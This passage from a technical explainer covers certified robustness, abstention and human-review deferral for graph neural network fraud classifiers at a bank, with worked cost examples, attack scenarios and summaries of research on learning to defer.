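If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and an abstention has a penalty of d, abstaining on the 100 accounts that fail the confidence test adds a penalty of 100d and avoids 40 errors. The test therefore lowers the total penalty if d is below 0.4.

By the same calculation, the certificate test withholds labels for 420 accounts and avoids 120 errors, so on an unattacked graph it is worthwhile only if d is below about 0.29. It helps mainly when there is an attack. An attacker might be able to change the classifier's labels for many of those 420 accounts, but with the test, no attack within the budget can make the bank return a wrong label for any of the 820 accounts that the classifier labels correctly on the clean graph.

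The accuracies in the table apply only to the unattacked graph. An attacker can change which accounts pass the tests by removing certificates from correct labels or strengthening wrong labels until they are certified.

### A threshold the attacker cannot cheat

An ordinary softmax score comes with no limit on how far an attack can move it. If the bank uses a smoothed classifier, however, the leading label's vote share can serve as the confidence score. As Scholten and colleagues proved, an attack can change any label's share by at most Δ. The share on the clean graph is therefore at least the observed share minus Δ, and the second test becomes

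(lower bound for the leader's share) − Δ ≥ t.

Suppose the attacker controls one neighbour, so that Δ is 0.142, and the threshold t is 0.6. An account with a clean share of 0.55 should fail, but an attack could raise its share to 0.692, which would pass the ordinary threshold. The certified threshold requires at least 0.742, which the attack can't reach. However, the bank then also abstains on unattacked accounts with shares between 0.6 and 0.742.

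If t is above one half, this test makes the first one unnecessary, because a label with more than half the votes on the clean graph must win there.

A vote share can still be high when the model's confidence is low, as it was for account P. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) addresses this problem for images by averaging the softmax score over many noisy copies of an image and calculating how far an attack could lower that average.

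The same idea works with message interception. Softmax scores lie between 0 and 1, so the average score can change by at most Δ, by the same argument as for vote shares. Account P averages about 0.55 and would fail a threshold of 0.6 even before the subtraction.

An average needs an allowance for sampling error, which can be large. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski point out that the earlier work on robust prediction sets by Zargarbashi and colleagues reported Cora-ML results only without this correction, so the guarantee for those results holds only as the number of copies approaches infinity. Their newer method checks whether each copy's score is at least some value τ. Because each result is yes or no, they can use Clopper-Pearson bounds, which are tighter. On CIFAR-10 images, about 150 copies were enough to produce small sets, whereas the older method needed about 2,000.

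They also found that for common kinds of noise the bound depends only on the share of "yes" copies and the budget. One calculation is therefore enough for every node. They use this for prediction sets, but it works for a confidence threshold as well. Suppose each copy loses links with probability 0.6 and gains none, and a fraudster may have added two payments. An observed share of p then guarantees a clean share of at least

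1 − (1 − p)/0.6².

This is at least 0.8 only when p is at least 0.928, so the bank can apply a threshold of 0.928 to every account. If the fraudster may instead have erased one payment, the guaranteed clean share is 0.6 × p, which can never reach 0.8, so the bank would have to abstain on every account.

On Cora-ML, the newer method gave smaller prediction sets than the older one when an attacker could add at most one feature entry and delete at most three. However, the test was transductive, and Zargarbashi and Bojchevski say that their method does not yet address a realistic, inductive threat model for graphs.

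### Forcing the system to abstain

An attacker may be satisfied if the bank gives no answer. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) describes such attacks on neural networks in general. The attacker adds a few malicious training examples that teach the network to respond to a hidden trigger. Certificates look normal when the owner tests the network on clean data. When the attacker later adds the trigger to an input, the certifier can no longer prove the prediction robust, and the system has to abstain. Poisoning 1% of the training data reduced the share of certified predictions by up to 95 percentage points. Existing backdoor defences, adapted to these attacks, had little or no effect.

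If the attacker can't poison the model, the bank can calculate its guaranteed coverage, which is the share of nodes it will answer under any attack within the budget. For the certificate test, this is at least the share of nodes with a certificate at 2r on the clean graph. After an attack of r changes, any graph within another r changes is within 2r of the clean graph. A node certified at 2r therefore has the same label on all these graphs, so it still qualifies for a certificate at r. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, prove a similar fact for images: moving an input changes its distance from the decision boundary by no more than the distance moved.

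The argument assumes that the certifier finds a proof whenever one exists. A conservative method may miss one on the attacked graph, so its guaranteed coverage must be calculated separately.

The rule holds exactly for partition voting. Each change can move one vote from the winner to a rival, so it lowers the certified radius by at most one. On the Amazon2M product network, Lai and colleagues certified correct labels for 83.4% of products against 20 changed links. So after any ten changes, at least 83.4% of products would still have a correct label and a certificate against ten more. Before the attack, 83.7% had a correct label and a certificate against ten changes, so an attacker could force very few extra abstentions.

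For message interception, the leader's margin on the clean graph must be above 4Δ to guarantee a certificate on the attacked graph, where Δ is the value for r attacked nodes. The attack can reduce the margin by 2Δ, and the certificate requires a remaining margin of more than 2Δ. This condition is slightly stricter than having a certificate at 2r. For one account two links away, the lead must be above 39.2 points, compared with 37.3 points for a certificate against two such accounts.

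Sampling increases the required lead. With 3,000 copies, a clean lead of about 48 points gives a 99% chance that a new vote after the attack will still support the certificate. Account A's lead of at least 45.6 points falls just short.

The certified confidence threshold has a similar drawback. An attack can lower the leader's share by Δ, and the test then subtracts another Δ. Ignoring sampling error, an account is therefore certain to pass only if its clean share is at least t + 2Δ, which is 88.4% when t = 0.6 and one neighbour is attacked.

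Forced abstention can also raise the error rate among the answers. Suppose 350 of the 1,000 accounts have a certificate at 2r, and 330 of those have the correct label. If the certificate test alone decides which accounts to answer, an attack might leave only those 330 correct answers and give certificates to all 180 wrong labels. The error rate would then be 180/510, or 35%, compared with 10% before the attack.

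A certified confidence threshold limits this damage, because wrong answers can come only from accounts that reach the threshold on the clean graph. If 40 wrong labels could pass the threshold and 250 correct labels are certain to pass, the error rate is at most 40/290, or 14%. These are upper limits, since one attack with a small total budget could probably affect only the accounts near its changes. To estimate these limits, the bank needs a graph it believes to be clean.

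### Sampling errors and software errors

With random votes, each guarantee can fail with probability α, and an attacker may be able to exploit this by trying repeatedly. If every small payment triggers a new vote and α is 0.01, a fraudster who makes 100 payments could get one false certificate on average. The bank can reduce this risk by using a smaller α or limiting how often it repeats the vote.

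Even a deterministic certificate is only as reliable as the program that computes it. For example, the networks of Leino and colleagues use a limit K_i on how fast the score of class i can change, and abstain unless the leading class j is ahead of every other class i by more than (K_i + K_j) · r. K_i is calculated by power iteration, which approaches the right value in steps. If the iteration stops too early, K_i can be too small and the system may certify an unsafe prediction.

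Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that attackers could exploit errors in earlier certifiers. They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof that the code is correct.

### Evidence from outside graphs

Laidlaw and Feizi tested an image classifier that uses a rule much like the certificate test. It abstains if an input is within a distance γ of the decision boundary. They measured natural error, the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier labels wrongly or abstains on, and adversarial error, the share for which an attacker can obtain a wrong label without causing an abstention.

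Let F(x) be the share of inputs whose distance from the boundary is below x, where the distance is negative if the classifier mislabels the input. For attacks up to size ε, natural error is F(γ) and adversarial error is at most F(ε − γ). If γ = ε, the bound on adversarial error is F(0), the classifier's ordinary error rate. This matches the guarantee of the certificate test at budget r. If γ = ε/2, both errors are at most F(ε/2).

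On CIFAR-10, with attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, the results were as follows:

| γ | Correct | Withheld | Wrong | Accuracy of answers | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 77.1% | 50.9% |
| 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 90.0% | 29.2% |
| 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 95.0% | 11.7% |

At γ = 4/255, the network would have mislabeled about 53% of the withheld images, compared with 23% of all images. Distance from the boundary was therefore a useful sign of error as well as vulnerability, at least for this network. But the system estimated distance by attacking each image, so it provides no certificates, and a stronger attack could find more errors.

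Laidlaw and Feizi also trained a network, CARL, to decide when to abstain. One version labelled 52.8% of images correctly, slightly more than in the last row of the table, with almost the same adversarial error (12.1%). The tests used six attacks on CARL and only one on the simpler rule, so the comparison may understate CARL's advantage.

*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves for two classes that abstaining on more inputs always raises natural error and lowers adversarial error, however the system chooses those inputs. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, because an abstention counts as a natural error but never as an adversarial one. The proof keeps the decision boundary fixed, so it doesn't rule out improving both measures by retraining the classifier.

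How much abstention can improve robustness depends on the attacker. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that abstention can at most double the attack size a system withstands. Any system that either answers correctly or abstains under attacks of size ε can be converted into a classifier that always answers and is equally robust to attacks of size ε/2. When the original system abstains, the new classifier searches within ε/2 of the input for one that the original does answer, and copies that label. This search is usually far too slow to use, but the construction shows which robustness claims are plausible.

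Tramèr checked 14 published methods for detecting attacks. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time, which suggests that the tests had overstated the detectors' robustness. Certified methods fit his theory much better. The provable error of one certified detector for CIFAR-10 was within three percentage points of the error his construction gives when applied to the best certified classifier.

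*On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) reaches a much more favourable conclusion for a different attacker, one that can move an input any distance in the network's internal representation, but only in random directions. Against this attacker, any classifier that always answers has at least one class for which the attack succeeds almost half the time. A classifier that answers only when a training example is very close can resist the attack if the classes are well separated. To fool it, the attacker has to move the input close to a training example of another class, and a random direction in a space with many dimensions almost never leads there.

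Tramèr's result is more relevant to a bank because it holds for any measure of distance, including the number of changed links, and because a fraudster can choose the most damaging changes instead of random ones.

A literature search found no published test of the combined rule on node classification, although it may have missed one. The closest studies each cover part of it. Kuchipudi and colleagues trained GNNs to abstain on nodes but did not use certificates. *AbstainGNN* labels whole graphs and leaves other graph tasks to future work. Scholten and colleagues certified nodes and measured statistical abstention but did not add a confidence threshold. A direct test would need nodes that were absent from training, and separate attacks on the label, the confidence score and the certificate.

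## Sending withheld nodes to human review

In the example of a thousand accounts, the certificate test withheld 42%. At that rate, a bank with 100,000 accounts would have 42,000 to review. If each review takes ten minutes, that is 7,000 hours of work, or more than four years for one full-time investigator. The GNN would have mislabelled 12,000 of these accounts, so even investigators who never make a mistake would need 35 minutes of review for every wrong label they prevent. Adding the confidence test would withhold another 10,000 accounts. Reviewing them would take another 1,667 hours but prevent 4,000 more wrong labels, which is 25 minutes of review for each.

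More computation can resolve some of these cases without human review. Lorenz and colleagues list slower, more precise certifiers as one possible fallback, which is what a system does when it abstains.

### Four ways to handle a withheld account

The bank can review every withheld account, delay the decision, use a simpler model that sees only each account's own features, or review only the accounts where a mistake would cost the most. The table compares these options for the 42,000 accounts, using assumed error rates of 5% for investigators, 30% for the simpler model overall, and 50% for the simpler model on the 6,000 accounts at the top of the ranking.

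| Option | Hours of review | Wrong labels | Accounts still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 7,000 | 2,100 | 0 |
| Delay every decision | 0 | 0 | 42,000 |
| Features-only model | 0 | 12,600 | 0 |
| Review the top 6,000, features-only model for the rest | 1,000 | 9,900 | 0 |

Delaying the decision works well for new accounts, which may soon have enough payments for a confident label. It is unsuitable for urgent payments and may leave honest customers unable to use their accounts.

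The features-only model gives every account a label, usually at some cost in accuracy. For an abstention rate a, Lorenz and colleagues write the average performance of the whole system as

(1 − a) · (performance of the main model) + a · (performance of the fallback).

Here that is 0.58 × 89.7% + 0.42 × 70%, or 81.4%, slightly below the GNN's 82.0% when it answers for every account.

In return, the fallback limits what an attacker can do by changing links after training. If the attack stays within the budget, each account gets either the GNN's label from the clean graph or the features-only label, which links cannot affect. If both labels are correct, the account is always labeled correctly. If only one is correct, the attacker may be able to make the system use the wrong one. The fallback offers no such protection against changed features.

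The bank can rank accounts for review by expected loss, which is the probability of a wrong label multiplied by the cost of the mistake. An account with a 10% chance of error and £10,000 at stake has an expected loss of £1,000. It ranks ahead of an account with a 40% chance of error and £500 at stake, which has an expected loss of £200, although ranking by confidence would reverse the order.

### When review lowers the total cost

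Reviewers cost money and make mistakes. Let p be the probability that the automatic label is wrong, q the probability that the reviewer is wrong, L the cost of a wrong label and c the cost of a review. The expected costs are

automatic answer: p · L

review: c + q · L

Review is cheaper when (p − q) · L is greater than c. Suppose a review costs £10, a wrong label costs £500 and reviewers are wrong 5% of the time:

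| Account | Chance that the automatic label is wrong | Cost of automatic answer | Cost of review | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 30% | £150 | £35 | review |
| T | 6% | £30 | £35 | automatic answer |

The two options cost the same when p = q + c/L, or 7%, so d should be 7% in Chow's rule. Counting only the reviewer's time would set d to 2% and send too many accounts to review.

For an account without a certificate, p also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose account T's label is wrong 6% of the time without an attack and 90% of the time with one. Review is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above about 1.2%, provided the attack does not also mislead the reviewer. The bank has to estimate that chance from past investigations, because it can't be inferred from a missing certificate.

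### Learning when to defer

Reviewers are better at some cases than others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer, which trains a model to take the reviewer's errors into account as well as its own. Let s_i be 1 if the model passes case i to the reviewer and 0 if it answers. Training minimises

Σ_i [ (1 − s_i) · (loss of the model's label) + s_i · (loss of the reviewer's label) ].

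If the reviewer's expected loss is the same for every case, each deferral carries a fixed penalty and the method reduces to ordinary abstention. The two differ when the model and the reviewer are less accurate on the same cases. Suppose the GNN correctly classifies 70% of a certain kind of account and investigators only 60%. With d = 0.2, Chow's rule sends these accounts to the investigators, while a model trained to defer classifies them itself.

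Madras and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, and on a set of health records. They simulated the reviewers with networks that had information the main model lacked. On COMPAS, the simulated reviewer had an error rate of 24%, compared with 29% for the model. In one test, they flipped 30% of the reviewer's decisions about younger defendants, which made the reviewer less accurate overall than the model. The best combinations of model and reviewer still outperformed either one alone, because the model deferred less often on younger defendants.

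However, the reviewer's advantage on COMPAS was artificial, because the extra information it received was whether the defendant had committed a violent offence after release, which reveals the answer for those who had.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replaced the training loss because minimising the original does not always give the best deferral decisions, even with unlimited data. Later methods handle several reviewers. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) treats each reviewer as an extra label with its own cost, much as NCwR-Cost treats rejection as an extra class. In *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022), people can make the decisions at first, and the classifier takes over more of them as it learns. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers cases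 where the available reviewers change.

### Fraud review with limited staff

If one investigator is better than everyone else at every kind of case, a method without workload limits sends that person the whole queue. Limits also make it risky to assign cases one at a time. Suppose two investigators can each take one more account, and their chances of being right are:

| Investigator | Account X | Account Y |
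|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 60% |

Giving X to the best available person leaves Y to investigator 2, for an expected total of 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping them gives 1.80.

*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) introduces a dataset for testing such assignments. It contains one million synthetic bank account applications, modelled on anonymised real ones, and decisions by a team of 50 synthetic analysts. A formula sets each analyst's chance of error from the details of the application and, for many analysts, the fraud model's score. The applications are separate rows in a table, so FiFAR is not a graph benchmark either.

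In each batch, the system declined the 5% of applications with the highest fraud scores, sent the next group to the analysts until they reached their limits, and accepted the rest. Alves and colleagues compared three ways to assign the cases:

- at random
- one by one, to the available analyst with the lowest predicted loss
- all together, to minimise the predicted loss for the whole batch

They ran 300 scenarios with different batch sizes, workloads, absences and teams. The table shows the loss for batches of 5,000 when analysts could review up to half of each batch and nobody was absent. In this loss, a missed fraud counts about 19 times as much as a wrongly declined application. Without analysts, the loss was 918.

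| Team | Random | One by one | Whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 750 | 776 | 768 |
| Standard analysts | 731 | 757 | 777 |
| Analysts who mostly follow the model's score | 814 | 905 | 784 |
| Analysts who consider few details | 764 | 758 | 737 |
| Analysts biased against older applicants | 712 | 712 | 682 |

Review lowered the loss for every team, but trying to match cases to analysts increased it for the mixed and standard teams. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to show when each analyst makes mistakes. A bank with few confirmed frauds could have the same problem, so random assignment is a sensible baseline.

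Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) obtained better results with DeCCaF, a method described in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. One shared model estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about a case, and a solver then assigns the whole batch within each analyst's workload limit. Training requires only one analyst's decision per case.

The DeCCaF experiments used similar applications, with teams of nine synthetic analysts and about 2,900 past decisions for each. In one typical scenario, the cost of errors per 100 cases was 4.58 for the classifier alone, 4.0 with random assignment, 3.63 with an earlier method for several reviewers and 3.4 with DeCCaF. DeCCaF was better in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, there was no clear difference between DeCCaF and random assignment.

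DeCCaF also trains its classifier on all cases, including those that analysts will probably handle. Some other methods let the classifier specialise in the cases it keeps, which lowers its accuracy on the rest. This is a problem when reviewers are absent or overloaded and the model has to classify those cases too.

### An attacker fills the queue

An attacker who can force abstentions can use up the reviewers' time. In the thousand-account example, only 350 accounts had a certificate at twice the required budget, so in the worst case an attack could raise the share withheld from 42% to 65%. For 100,000 accounts, the review workload would rise from 7,000 hours to about 10,800.

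A much smaller attack can cause trouble if the team has little spare time. Suppose 600 cases arrive each day and the team can review 660. If an attacker adds 200 cases a day, the backlog grows by 140 a day and reaches 1,400 after ten days, a wait of about two days. Lorenz and colleagues describe a similar risk for an app store, where malicious submissions could overwhelm the staff who check apps by hand and so delay legitimate updates.

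Attackers can also target the choice of reviewer. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) shows that small changes to an input can send it to a less suitable reviewer, or to one the attacker chooses. A reviewer paid per case could profit from this. The paper's defence trains the system against worst-case changes to numerical inputs, so it does not directly protect against changes to the graph's links.

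A flood may appear in the logs as a jump in abstentions for lack of a certificate, with little change in abstentions for low confidence. The new cases may also share recent links or a few neighbours. Misrouting may increase one reviewer's share of the cases without lengthening the queue.

The bank can limit the damage by reviewing linked cases together and reserving some review time for the accounts with the highest expected loss. It should not lower the certificate budget to shorten a long queue, because the attacker could then change labels that the system would otherwise have withheld.

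### Reviewers see the same altered evidence

If a fraudster slows down transfers to look honest, an investigator who sees only the transfer record may make the same mistake as the GNN. Suppose reviewers normally misjudge 5% of accounts but misjudge 60% of those with altered records. For an altered account, review costs £10 + 0.6 × £500, or £310. If the GNN mislabels 90% of these accounts, review still saves £140 per account, but reviewers miss most of the fraud.

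Showing reviewers the model's score can add to the problem. In FiFAR, the team that mostly followed the score had the highest loss of any team under each assignment method. FiFAR's analysts are synthetic, so this is only an indication of what might happen with real ones.

Ordinary logs can look normal during such an attack, because reviewers agree with the model and close cases quickly. The errors appear later, when customers report losses or a second investigator checks a sample using other records. The bank should record the evidence the reviewer saw and compare the outcome with evidence that the account's owner could not change.

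Such evidence costs money, and not every reviewer benefits equally from it. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, choose the reviewer and the extra information together. Their rule picks the pair with the lowest expected cost of errors plus fees. In the invented example below, a wrong label costs £500 and a login record from the bank's own servers costs £15:

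| Reviewer | Login record? | Error rate | Fees | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | no | 40% | £10 | £210 |
| Investigator | yes | 8% | £25 | £65 |
| Specialist | no | 20% | £40 | £140 |
| Specialist | yes | 18% | £55 | £145 |

Without the record, the specialist is the better choice. With it, the ordinary investigator is both cheaper and more accurate.

### Some groups wait longer than others

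Accounts with few or mixed neighbours tend to be harder to certify, and a trained selector may reject most of a minority class. Overall coverage can hide this. Suppose the system classifies 760 of 950 legitimate accounts and 10 of 50 fraudulent ones. It covers 77% of all accounts but only 20% of the fraudulent ones. This may be acceptable if reviewers deal with the other 40 fraudulent accounts promptly. Honest customers with few links may also face more delays.

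Abstention can also widen accuracy gaps between groups among the answered accounts. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested confidence thresholds on five image and text datasets. Average accuracy rose as coverage fell, but the groups with the lowest accuracy benefited less or not at all. On MultiNLI, where models judge whether one sentence follows from another, lowering coverage to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On CelebA, where models identify hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell.

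Withholding low-confidence predictions lowers a group's accuracy on the remaining nodes when its errors have higher confidence scores than its correct answers. Suppose a classifier labels 60 of a group's 100 nodes correctly. If the threshold keeps 30 of the correct answers and 30 of the 40 errors, accuracy on the remaining nodes is 50%, down from 60%. Reviewers never see those 30 errors, because they receive only the withheld nodes.

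Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a reference that gave the same numbers of correct and wrong answers but chose them without regard to group, to check whether the thresholds were treating groups unequally. The real classifiers were substantially less accurate on the worst groups than the reference. When they trained models to have similar accuracy across groups at full coverage, abstention improved accuracy for every group. That training requires a group label for each example. None of the datasets was a graph, so a bank would have to measure the effect on its own accounts.

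Review can reduce or increase such differences. In the tests by Madras and colleagues, the model learned to defer at different rates for different groups to counteract a biased reviewer. In FiFAR, the fraud model wrongly declined applicants in one age group about three times as often as in the other. Random assignment with the mixed team lowered the overall loss but made this ratio slightly worse.

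### When the graph or the model changes

A score or certificate applies only to the graph and trained network it was calculated for. In a GNN with k layers, a new link can affect accounts up to k links from either end. If every account has six links and the GNN has two layers, that is up to 37 accounts around each end (1 + 6 + 30), or 74 in total. With 5,000 new links a day, updating after every link could take 370,000 calculations, while updating all 100,000 accounts once a night would take 100,000.

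The effects can reach further in a model that spreads scores along random walks. A certificate against added links can also depend on distant accounts, because an attacker could link the target to any of them.

The bank can keep using an old certificate if its radius is larger than required. Suppose an account has a certified radius of 15 changed links, the required budget is 10, and three links have changed since the last calculation. Any graph within 12 changes of the new one is within 15 of the old one, so the certificate still holds at a radius of 12. The bank doesn't have to recalculate until more than five links have changed. If the certificate has separate budgets for additions and deletions, each new link reduces the addition budget by one. If a feature changes, the bank has to recalculate unless the certificate also covers features. Confidence scores have no such margin, so the bank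 has to update them after each relevant change.

The effect of a newly reviewed label depends on how the bank uses it. If the GNN uses known labels as input features, the new label can affect scores and certificates throughout its receptive field. If the bank retrains the GNN, it has to recalculate every score and certificate and set a new threshold on held-out labels. Partition voting for training labels is an exception because one new label lowers each certified radius by at most one.

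Reviewed labels can also be wrong. If reviewers mislabel 5% of nodes, 1,000 new labels include about 50 errors, but the certificate in the earlier example of 80 voting networks covered only 15 changed labels. A bank that trains on reviewed labels needs a poisoning budget that covers its reviewers' mistakes as well as deliberate attacks.

### What to monitor

A certified ratio measured before launch predicts the review workload only while the live data resemble the test data. Once the system is running, the bank should track:

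- **Coverage by group.** Useful groups include account age, number of links and predicted label. Coverage by true label requires a random sample of all accounts, because the bank does not know the true labels of most accounts.
- **Audited error among answered accounts.** The bank should investigate a random sample of accounts that received an automatic label. If it finds nine errors among 300, the error rate is 3%, with a 95% upper bound of about 5.2%. At ten minutes each, this audit takes 50 hours.
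- **Queue length.** The bank should record daily arrivals, completed reviews and the age of the oldest case, both overall and for each reviewer.
- **Abstentions by cause.** Separate counts for low confidence, undecided votes and missing certificates show whether a longer queue calls for better data, more computation or an investigation of a possible attack. Expired certificates need their own count, or a delayed update could look like an attack.

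Reviewers also need random audits. In the DeCCaF paper, Alves and colleagues point out that a system may make the best analysts' results look worse by sending them the hardest cases. They suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which allows a fair comparison and provides new training data if the analysts' behaviour changes.
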